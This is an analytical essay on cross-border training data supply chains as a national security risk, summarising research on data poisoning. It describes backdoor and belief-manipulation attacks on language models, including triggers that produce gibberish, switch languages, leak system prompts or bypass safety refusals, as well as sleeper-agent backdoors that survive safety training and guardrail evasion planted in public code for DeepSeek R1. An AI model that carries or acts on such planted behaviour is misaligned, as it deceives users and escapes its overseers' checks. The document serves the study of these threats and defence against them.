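# Cross-border training data supply chains as a national security attack surface

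## How training data reaches a model

A large language model learns to predict text from examples, and people in many countries make those examples. Some write web pages and never find out that a model learned from them. Others work for contractors, ranking a model's answers or building tasks for it to practice on. Other models also generate some of the examples. The training data supply chain is everyone who writes, hosts, collects, filters, labels or generates this material. It is part of a model's attack surface, which is all the points where an adversary could affect the system. How much a foreign state could exploit the supply chain depends on how data gets from its source into a model.

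### From a web page to a corpus

Most training text starts as a web page, often written by one person and hosted on a server run by another. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages, then collects it. The most important crawler for open research belongs to Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, free to use. According to its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl held 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts, and 479 million of the addresses were new to the crawler. No crawl covers the whole web, because site owners can opt out and the crawler favors sites near the center of the web's network of links.

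A saved page is mostly markup, menus and scripts, so software next reduces it to plain text. In Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl, the raw files took up about 83 tebibytes compressed, and the plain text took up under 6. Many corpus builders extract their own text from the raw files instead of using the text Common Crawl provides.

Filtering comes next and removes far more than it keeps. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is an unusually well-documented case because the institute published the data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports starting with 104 Common Crawl archives, which held 252.6 billion documents. Rules against spam, adult sites, garbled or repetitive text and anything not in English cut that to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left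 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored every document for quality, and the team sampled the high scorers more heavily, some up to seven times. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final pretraining mix, or roughly one for every eighty at the start.

The author of a page has almost no control over this process. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies how planted text could enter training data this way. It models the chance of success as the product of three probabilities: that the text gets onto a page, that the crawler and text extractor preserve it, and that the filters let it through. If any of these probabilities is low, the text is unlikely to reach the training data.

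Open corpora depend heavily on Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues put its share at 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and at 100% for two other widely used corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), the raw pool for DCLM is everything Common Crawl collected before 2023, which amounts to 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). FineWeb, which the AI company Hugging Face hosts, grows as new Common Crawl snapshots appear, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) says that FineWeb's users must also accept Common Crawl's terms.

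The 97% figure counts documents in the pool from which the Olmo team selected its training data. Academic papers are much longer than web pages, so Common Crawl's share of the pool falls to about 87% when counted in tokens. Common Crawl supplied 76% of the tokens the model actually trained on. A separate collection of math pages, another 2.6%, also came from Common Crawl originally, which brings the total to nearly 79%. By any of these counts, most of the data came from Common Crawl, an organization with about 18 staff.

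Less is known about the training data of commercial models. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. The largest developers mostly keep their current data mixes secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far the figure still holds for them.

### What happens after the web text

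Web text dominates pretraining, the first and longest stage. Later stages use much less data, and developers choose it much more deliberately.

Ettinger and colleagues in Seattle built one of the most open models available. After pretraining, they put it through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, heavy in synthetic math problems, code and questions with answers. Nearly 2% of those tokens were reasoning traces written by QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

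Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually has three steps. The developer first trains the model on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good answers. The developer then uses preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same request and a record of which answer is better. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards success. The suppliers are annotators who write and compare answers, engineers who build tasks and graders, and, increasingly, other models that do the same jobs. Olmo 3's demonstrations include synthetic examples with long chains of reasoning.

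*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that these smaller and narrower datasets are easier to influence than the web. That is plausible for someone who works for a contractor, but few outsiders have access to a company's preference data, while anyone can publish a web page.

Developers also use models to help decide which data to keep. The Olmo team used Google's Gemma 3 to find academic documents that exposed personal information. The resources that accompany FineWeb include page annotations from Meta's Llama 3 and a classifier that picks out educational pages. A full list of a corpus's suppliers would include the makers of these tools, even if they wrote none of the training text.

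### Three meanings of "foreign"

"Foreign" training data can mean different things, one of which is data stored on servers in another country. By that definition, Common Crawl is entirely American, since Amazon stores the archive in Northern Virginia.

The second meaning concerns who made the data, and by that measure the same archive looks very different. According to Common Crawl's statistics, European domains account for 29.7% of its pages in 2026 and Asian domains for 8.9%. Russia's .ru is the largest national domain at 4.6%, slightly ahead of Germany's .de. Another 45% of pages are under .com and .net, which are not tied to a location. These figures are a weak guide to authorship, because a company in Moscow can register a .com address and a Californian can post on a German forum. They also describe the crawl before filtering. A corpus like Dolma 3 keeps only English text, so it drops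 most Russian-language pages but can keep English pages from Russian publishers.

The third meaning is legal. Every dataset passes through companies and individuals who could change it, and each of them is subject to some government's orders. American law binds Common Crawl and Amazon, but not most of the people whose pages they copy. A contractor abroad has to obey its own government even if it stores everything on an American cloud.

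The three can differ widely. Suppose a company in London trains a model called Heron on data it buys or downloads from suppliers in five countries.

| Supplier | Where the data sits | Who made it | Whose law binds the handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web archive in the United States | Virginia | Site owners and commenters all over the world | American |
| An annotation firm in Kenya | London | Workers in Nairobi, who compare Heron's answers | Kenyan |
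| A studio in Poland | Warsaw | Polish engineers, who build coding tasks with graders | Polish and EU |
| A translation firm in Brazil with a Chinese parent company | São Paulo | Brazilian translators | Brazilian, with Chinese law over the parent |
| An AI lab in China that lets anyone download its model | London, where Heron's developer runs that model | The Chinese lab's model | British for the text, Chinese for the lab |

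The American archive is stored in the United States and subject to US law, but people in other countries wrote much of it. An article from a Russian news site can be stored in Virginia for years, and no American institution has any say over what the site publishes next. Heron's developer uses the Chinese lab's model to generate all the synthetic text on its own machines in London, so nobody in China handles the text. Any influence China has over it came earlier, when the lab trained the model under Chinese law. Restricting data by where it is stored would therefore miss both sources, while restricting it by who wrote it would cover nearly everything, including many harmless pages such as recipes.

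### What counts as poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The attacker can have several aims, which require different evidence.

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a topic. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) defines this formally for image classifiers. The function *P*(*x*) equals 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the model's accuracy on the buyer's private test data to reach at least *a*\*, the level at which the buyer accepts the model. The attacker also wants the model to answer differently from an honestly trained model for every *x* with *P*(*x*) = 1. These goals conflict little, because the buyer does not know the trigger and so has no reason to include it in the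 test data. Good test scores are therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

In belief manipulation, the attacker wants the model to favor some claim, product or party in ordinary answers to anyone who asks, without a trigger. Graf and colleagues measure this by taking a sentence that prefers, say, Airbus to Boeing, swapping the two names, and checking which version the model assigns a higher probability. The attack has succeeded if, across many such pairs, the model consistently favors the attacker's choice more than a clean model does. The comparison is essential because each answer may look normal on its own, and a clean model may have leanings too.

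The third aim is to make the model worse. Hershkovitz calls an attack untargeted when it lowers the model's overall performance, and routine testing is most likely to detect this kind of damage. A narrower attack makes the model useless on only one subject. Graf and colleagues classify an attack as degradation when certain phrases make a model answer with nonsense, though that is also a backdoor by the definition above. The categories describe the attacker's aim, and one attack can fit two of them.

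Of the problems that resemble poisoning, the closest is accidental contamination, in which false, slanted or unsuitable material gets into a corpus without anyone intending to affect a model. (Machine learning researchers also use "contamination" for test questions that leak into training data.) Models can also acquire something like a backdoor by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a false shortcut such as linking cows to grassy backgrounds. The difference between contamination and poisoning is intent. A ministry poisons a corpus if it publishes propaganda so that models will absorb it, but not if it publishes the same articles for human readers, even if models absorb every word. Because the text could be identical in both cases, the corpus alone will often not show which one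 occurred.

Manipulated retrieval affects a chatbot after training. Many chatbots retrieve web pages while composing an answer, so a false page can mislead them even if it was never in a training set. Hershkovitz treats tampering with these sources as a form of poisoning, but the distinction is useful in practice. A retrieval problem ends when the page disappears or the chatbot stops retrieving it, whereas what a model learns in training remains until further training removes it. A chatbot that repeats a false story from last week very probably retrieved it rather than learned it in training.

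Theft of training data and tampering with weights complete the list. A thief copies the data without changing the model's behavior. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief that divides the data side of AI into seven components, Sherman (2025) points out that encryption and access controls guard against theft but do little about poisoned data. The developer collects that data voluntarily and brings it inside those protections. Weights are the numbers a model has at the end of training, and an attacker who can edit them directly does not need the data. Hershkovitz calls this model poisoning. It requires access to the model or its training process, which is much more access than a website or a job as an annotator provides.

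### Where the worry came from

Attacks on training data predate language models. Gu and colleagues trace them to attempts to corrupt spam filters so that they would block legitimate mail. Their own paper examined attacks on neural networks by suppliers. They trained a classifier of American street signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carried a particular sticker, the trigger, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. Some of the damage remained after they retrained the network on Swedish signs: accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. Their hypothetical attacker was an outside company that ran the whole training process, which gave it far more power than someone who only supplies data. In February 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a program called TrojAI to detect such backdoors. Work began in 2020,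 with a second phase in 2022. The program concentrated on finished models because, as Reese and colleagues explain, organizations often get their models from others and cannot see the training data. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave more prominence to data suppliers, particularly foreign ones. The "well" is the stock of shared datasets, pretrained models and software libraries that nearly all developers use, and the brief discusses it alongside Russian and Chinese operations that had already corrupted ordinary software at its source. Its simplest example is a data collector who secretly works for a foreign intelligence agency and labels fighter jets as passenger jets, though Lohn thought this might be too easy to catch.

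## The argument that foreign data is a security risk, step by step

Lohn's example of the mislabeled fighter jets describes an attack that could happen. Whether governments should spend much money guarding against such attacks depends on a longer argument. Hershkovitz makes it at the length of a short book, with support from Israel's cyber directorate and defense ministry. Others have made it in blogs on military law and in the defense press. The versions differ, but the argument needs five premises:

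1. Developers depend on data that people under a rival state's authority write, host or handle.
2. That state can change some of this data without the developer noticing.
3. The change survives filtering and later training.
4. The effect serves the state better than cheaper means would.
5. Developers cannot find or undo the change at an acceptable cost.

All five premises have to hold for the same attack. The evidence for different premises often comes from different attacks, which makes this requirement easy to miss. For example, Russian site owners supply many of the pages in a web crawl, and staff at an annotation firm could alter preference data that never passes through a web filter. These facts concern two different routes, so together they do not show that either route works.

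### Evidence on dependence, access, survival and repair

Premise 1 is true if "depend" only means "use", but developers may be able to do without much of this material, as the Olmo team did when it kept only English web text. Comparing a model trained with a rival country's data to one trained without it would test this directly. For contractors, it would be useful to know a developer's suppliers, which governments have authority over each, and how long it would take to replace one. Commercial developers rarely publish such information.

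A government can publish new pages on the open web whenever it likes, so premise 2 mostly depends there on whether anyone notices. Changing other people's pages is harder and depends partly on a state's technical power over web traffic. By contrast, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors, argues that an attacker generally needs inside access to poison the data used in the later stages of training (post-training), because most of that data comes from private sources.

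Contractors who supply training data already have inside access. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) mentions that adversaries could infiltrate the outside firms that supply fine-tuning data, but adds that researchers have studied the practicality of this less. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check post-training data less strictly than web text because they expect attacks from the internet and underestimate insiders. A team could test this by altering a known share of an annotation firm's labels, with the firm's consent, and seeing whether the customer noticed.

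Experiments already bear on premise 3, but each covers only part of the path from web page to finished model. The experiments showing that about 250 documents can backdoor a model assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data, so they did not test whether the documents would get past a crawler and a filter. Other studies cover what happens after pretraining. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), earlier work showed that behavior planted in pretraining can survive training on demonstrations and preferences, but measured only what a chatbot wrote. The paper addresses the harder question of whether the poison can still make an agent, a model that acts through software tools, take a harmful action after all of its agent training. A complete test would follow marked text from a live page through every stage to the deployed model.

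Premise 5 depends on who is paying, since an air force might accept a cost that a chatbot company would refuse. Mark Ginsberg, a writer on technology and security, says in Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (2026) that developers can fix a poisoned model only by retraining it completely, which is expensive and which they usually do not do. Hershkovitz lists some partial repairs, such as removing suspect parts of the network, but agrees that retraining on verified clean data is the most reliable remedy. But developers often train new models anyway, so the extra expense could be modest if they knew which documents to leave out. The best evidence on this premise would come from blind trials in which one team plants a backdoor and another has a fixed budget to find it.

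### Why a state might choose poison

Premise 4 is about strategy and gets less attention than the technical premises. Some of the frankest evidence of motive is American. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argued that the United States should secretly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI under its covert action statute, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. Conti wrote in a personal capacity, and his article is not evidence that any government has adopted the idea. But his reasoning would appeal to officers elsewhere, because poisoning requires little from the attacker, burdens the defender heavily, and is hard to trace. In OODA Loop's *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must*, the intelligence analyst Emilio Iasiello gives nearly the same reasons why states would want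 to poison data, though his examples are invented.

The potential gains from corrupting data are also growing. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that the increasing use of AI to analyze large amounts of data makes data corruption possible as a military strategy, which could have profound consequences for civilian uses of data too. They point to decision support systems, which process large volumes of data and recommend actions to commanders. The American military has used one, the Maven Smart System, for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that errors in such systems could cause misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human is formally in control.

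This is a good reason to expect attacks on military data in general, but a weaker one to expect attacks on training data, because a commander's system also takes in new imagery and reports. An enemy can falsify those on the day of the battle, for example with decoys.

The most distinctive advantage a state has over other poisoners is that it can give orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, obliges organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A government with that kind of authority over an annotation firm does not need to bribe its staff or break into its computers. But using that authority would put an export industry at risk, because customers who found out would probably drop the firm and perhaps its competitors in the same country.

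States are also better placed to wait than criminals who want money quickly, which matters because months or years can pass between the publication of a page and the release of a model trained on it. Hershkovitz describes state-sponsored operations as patient, persistent and plausibly deniable.

How much they risk is less clear. Samuel White, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, points out in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that poisoning mostly takes place before a war, while the law of armed conflict applies only once a war exists, which leaves much of the activity in a legal gap. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers of AI systems, but think the risk of exposure restrains them, since exposure would harm their diplomatic relations and might provoke retaliation. These views are compatible, because a state that faces little legal penalty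 may still worry about how its victim would respond to proof of an attack.

Hershkovitz's most ambitious claim is that a backdoor can lie dormant for years if its trigger appears only in a crisis, such as a marking on military vehicles or a kind of radio interference found only in war. The model would pass every peacetime test and then fail when its users relied on it most, and the failure might look like an ordinary malfunction. Hershkovitz says this creates a "deterrence deficit", because defenders cannot threaten to punish an attack they have not detected.

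The same secrecy limits the attacker, because a state cannot deter anyone with a weapon it has to hide. A dormant backdoor is therefore worth having only if the state eventually uses it, and it has to keep working until then. Developers replace their leading models every few months. The poisoned text could survive in old web archives and enter the next model, but it would have to get through that developer's filters again. A dormant backdoor makes more sense against a system that an army keeps for a decade than against a commercial chatbot.

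### Why it might not bother

Anyone can download Common Crawl, including developers in a country that has poisoned it. White warns that poisoned data "rarely stays confined" to one military system, because civilian and military users share and reuse datasets. White also warns that removing it from a trained model can be impossible. A state that poisons shared training text may therefore damage its own models too.

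A state that poisons training data could use a narrow trigger to limit the harm to itself. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons a coding model so that it writes exploitable bugs only when it recognizes American software. That would protect Chinese code, but not the many Chinese companies that run American software. A government could also tell its own laboratories which text to leave out, but then more people would know about the poisoning. The risk to the attacker mostly disappears when the goal is to manipulate beliefs, since a state that wants the world to accept its account of a war will be happy for its own models to repeat it.

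States have also accepted this kind of damage before. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil producer.

The state's lack of control is a more serious problem. It cannot decide when a developer will next train a model, which pages will survive the filters, or how those pages will affect the model. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning the open web a "spray and pray" operation. Even Conti, who recommends poisoning, cautions that corrupted data may make an enemy system statistically more likely to misidentify its targets, rather than ensure that it does. Conti also foresees that the enemy could blame the United States if a poisoned system killed civilians. A state can make up for some of this uncertainty by trying many times, since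 web pages are cheap. It can gain more control by working through a contractor, but only if the target hires that contractor.

Attackers have good alternatives to web poisoning, some of them easier. A government that wants chatbots to repeat a story this week can publish it and hope that they retrieve it, without waiting for a training run. For sabotage, people inside the AI company are more useful than web pages. Conti thinks a compromised engineer would give the best chance of success but would also be the hardest and riskiest method to arrange. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, Chinese operatives steal the credentials of an AI company's engineers before planting anything in public code. With that much access, they might have been able to steal the model or alter its private data directly. Stolen credentials can therefore replace web poisoning as well as help it succeed.

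Poisoned training data can stay effective longer than a stolen login, which a company can find in its records and cancel, or a bribed engineer, who may confess. Once a model has learned from the data, the attacker needs no further access.

Hershkovitz notes that defense and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models for their own use, so an adversary could also use poisoned data to influence a classified system without breaching a classified network. One corrupted dataset or model might affect many agencies at once, which Hershkovitz calls a "one-to-many" risk. If a falsehood in the model had also spread to Wikipedia and the news, analysts who checked the model's answer there would find it confirmed.

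Hershkovitz and Conti both count lost confidence as a gain for the attacker, because commanders who distrust their AI may hesitate or return to slower methods. But if that is the attacker's aim, spreading a convincing rumor of poisoning would take less effort than poisoning the data.

Premise 4 is most plausible when poisoning the data requires almost no extra resources from the state, because it already publishes the text or has authority over the contractor. It is also plausible when the target is a closed system built on public models. Almost any other method looks better than data poisoning for a government that wants a specific result in a specific week.

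### The public record so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a case of a state planting a backdoor in a deployed model through its training data.

Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks of this kind "are already occurring in the wild". Their example, which is the nearest case, involves a single security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator. According to an account that Pliny co-wrote, Pliny put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. If the account is accurate, an outsider with no special resources can affect a major commercial model through the open web. The case is not evidence of whether any government has tried.

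Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases. In one, Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages within 16 hours of its launch in 2016. Two others were demonstrations by researchers, one on web datasets and one on a model for prescribing the blood thinner warfarin. Only the fourth, the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin sites, involves a state's interests, and the evidence concerns slanted articles rather than a hidden trigger. Hershkovitz writes that investigators have traced several attacks on public model repositories to contractors and firms aligned with states, but cites only technical papers, surveys and a law article for this, and none of their titles mentions a real incident.

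The Ukrainian Week's article *Data poisoning* goes further, saying that Russia specializes in embedding hidden triggers that respond to geopolitical keywords, and that researchers have found the effects of poisoning on topics such as Ukraine and Western institutions. But a model could give slanted answers on those topics just because it was trained on a lot of slanted text. To show that a model has a backdoor, someone would have to find the trigger and demonstrate that the model behaves differently without it.

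The lack of a publicly known case is only weak evidence that there has been no attack. A good backdoor is hard to find, few people outside the developers can inspect the training data, and a government that found a backdoor might keep it secret. But investigators have repeatedly caught states planting malicious code in ordinary software, even though the states tried to hide it. States may have left training data alone because they have better options, or nobody may have looked hard enough, and the public record is consistent with both explanations.

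### What a border adds

Criminals and disgruntled employees can also poison data, and a given text affects a model in the same way whoever wrote it. Hershkovitz lists criminal groups among the likely attackers and gives the example of a poisoned fraud detector that overlooks illegal payments. Banerjee and Aarne leave such groups off their list of main threats because ransomware and theft pay better for less work. They may disagree with Hershkovitz partly because they have different models in mind. A thief could profit from corrupting a bank's fraud detector, but usually has no obvious way to profit from corrupting a general-purpose language model.

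Domestic insiders are harder to dismiss, since they have better access than almost any foreigner. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee in San Francisco to poison data that never leaves California, and a rule against foreign suppliers would not stop this.

A border mainly changes who can give a contractor orders and who can punish it. If a contractor in Texas corrupts a Californian company's data, the company can sue and a prosecutor can bring charges. If a foreign government orders a contractor in its own country to do the same, the company would need help from police and courts that may answer to that government. It is therefore reasonable to check nationality when choosing a contractor. Nationality is much less useful for judging web pages, because a developer often does not know who wrote them and has no contract to enforce.

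Country-of-origin labels can also hide the earlier models a product depends on and the behavior it inherits from them, according to research by the networking company Cisco reported in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026). A buyer who avoids Chinese suppliers may still end up with a model derived from a Chinese one.

### Four test cases

The definition of data poisoning, which turns on the intent to change a model, settles some cases easily and needs repair for others.

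When a crawler copies articles that a state newspaper wrote for readers at home, the result is contamination. It is still contamination if the editors learn that chatbots repeat their articles and are pleased, as long as they would have published the same text anyway. It becomes poisoning when they do something that makes sense only as a way to reach models, such as publishing huge numbers of articles that hardly anyone reads. Premise 2 is also weak here, since the newspaper's name is on the page and a developer can exclude the whole site.

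Excluding a newspaper from the training data does not recover the reporting that its government prevented. Ginsberg notes that Iran shut down its internet in January 2026 during domestic unrest, that Israel limits reporters' access to Gaza, that Gulf states control coverage of missile strikes, and that the US government has pressed satellite companies to publish less. These restrictions affect what models learn about the region, but they are not poisoning, and friendly governments are responsible for some of them.

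A contractor whose government orders it to skew labels is the clearest case of poisoning. It counts as poisoning whether or not the annotators know, because the intent is that of the officials who give the order. The annotators might be honestly following written instructions that a manager has changed. This case also fits the argument best, because the developer relies on the firm, the state has authority over the firm, and the altered data goes straight into post-training. Premise 5 is the most open to doubt, because the developer could pay a second firm in another country to label a sample of the same examples, then compare the results.

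Commercial spam is usually contamination. Hershkovitz treats link farms and other search manipulation as forerunners of data poisoning because they also corrupt a shared source of information for private gain. But their makers wanted to fool search engines, and any effect on language models was a side effect. A company is poisoning data if it fills the web with praise of its own headphones so that future models will recommend them, even if no state is involved and the headphones are good. If it only wants today's chatbots to find the pages, it is manipulating retrieval.

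The last case is a model that a laboratory builds to comply with its country's censorship law. The laboratory deliberately chooses training data that will make the model avoid certain subjects, so by the definition above it has poisoned its own model. Nearly all post-training would also count as poisoning, since developers choose demonstrations to change how a model behaves. The definition must therefore also require that whoever places or alters the data acts without the agreement of the developer whose model it changes. The censored model is then not poisoned. If a company in London trains a second model on the censored model's output and the second model avoids the same subjects, it is contaminated rather than poisoned, unless the laboratory or its government shaped the output to influence foreign models.

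Banerjee and Aarne consider open political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. They add that removing it is harder, partly because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

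## How much poisoned text it takes to change a model

Until late 2025, researchers mostly measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the corpus, or a billion tokens per trillion. If attackers did need a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to plant proportionally more.

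If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, a larger corpus helps the attacker because it offers more places to plant them. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish these possibilities because they trained all of their models on 100 billion tokens, so a given share of poisoned text was always the same amount.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* separated the two. Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, extending the range down to 6 billion tokens. They scattered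 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team chose it partly because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and random characters score very high. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

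The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed at every size with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data that is, and how many such documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of it.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
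|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The share falls by a factor of 43 from the top row to the bottom, and the attack works in both. If anything, the larger models were slightly easier to poison. According to charts from Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240, while the others reached 400 or more. The smallest model was also the last to pick up the backdoor.

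### Other behaviors, and what clean training does

Gibberish might be a special case, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Whether the backdoor worked again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update of its weights. The team suspects a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior.

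Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They also taught the German backdoor to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It worked more than 80% of the time once the dataset held somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether it had 1,000 examples in total or 100,000.

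For the GPT-3.5 runs, they fitted the success rate to a formula:

success ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples in it. Every extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which pushes the success rate toward 1. The size of the dataset matters much less. By this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 than in one of 1,000. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula. The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

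Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but slowly in pretraining. When the team poisoned Pythia near the end of its run and then continued with clean text, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took longer than the last. Backdoors that started equally strong faded at different speeds depending on how the team mixed in the poison, but three cases were too few to explain why. The clean text also stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident. Clean data was more effective in fine-tuning, where 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero when all the poison came first.

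### Count or share?

Some later results do not fit a simple rule based on the number of poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can make it more effective. In one set of runs, the team fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, again with a backdoor that makes the model switch to German. The backdoor appeared in none of the nine runs with batches of 16 to 64 examples, but in all three runs with batches of 256, at peak rates of 24%, 2% and 24%. The number and share of poisoned examples were the same in every run, so neither can explain the difference. The type of clean data also mattered, since the backdoor disappeared when the team replaced all the clean examples, which were sequences of numbers, with ordinary instructions.

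There is some evidence that the number of poisoned tokens also matters for belief manipulation, which has no trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, but they used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so the counts can be calculated. Their 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% poison and their 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on a little under 300,000 poisoned tokens. Before any post-training, their preference for the favored company rose by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, nearly the same effect despite the tenfold difference in share. Another pair of models, each trained on 500,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens, matched less well, at 16.0 and 11.2 points. This evidence is suggestive at best,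 because the models also differed in size and the experiment used only three pairs of companies.

Share matters more clearly when the aim is to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed corrupted text into the pretraining data of small models and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. They write *ε* for the poisoned share and define the damage as

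Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

The damage, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the share of poisoned text, ε. In the formula Δ ≈ *Cε^a*, both *C* and *a* changed with model size and training time. Surprisingly, *a* was not a whole number. In a smooth model of training, a small share of poison moves the best weights by an amount proportional to *ε*. The clean model is already at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so this shift raises the loss only in proportion to *ε*². Cutting the poison tenfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold.

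Halder and colleagues think rare examples break this rule. Models learn much of what they know from unusual data, so limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps out some poison but also discards useful information. Under the best balance between the two, damage grows as a fractional power of the amount of poison. They prove this for a simplified regression problem in which the chance of an example larger than *t* falls as *t*^(−*q*). The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) if the number of parameters grows in step with the data, and 2 − 2/*q* if data is plentiful relative to parameters. With *q* = 4, a tenfold cut in the poison reduces the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and about 32 in the second. They offer the link to real language models only as a hypothesis.

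Backdoors may differ from general damage because clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it doesn't teach the model that the trigger means something else, and adding more clean text changes little. Poison meant to make a model worse at everything is counteracted by the whole corpus. A planted belief about Boeing should fall somewhere in between, since clean text does discuss Boeing, but nobody seems to have tested this directly by varying the amount of clean text on the subject.

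### What survives post-training

Most people use models that have been through post-training, so a backdoor is of little use if post-training removes it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that some backdoors in Claude models remained after standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. But Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team planted those backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. An attacker who can only publish web pages cannot do this.

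Zhang and colleagues therefore put their poison in the pretraining data. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters and then turned them into chatbots with clean demonstrations and preference data. At 0.1% poison, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect:

- A gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger.
- A backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions beat an existing prompt-stealing method in models above a billion parameters.
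- Belief manipulation shifted the models' preferences between products, and their answers to factual comparisons, without any trigger.
- A backdoor meant to make the model answer harmful requests did not produce measurably more unsafe answers, although the trigger often made the model's writing fall apart.

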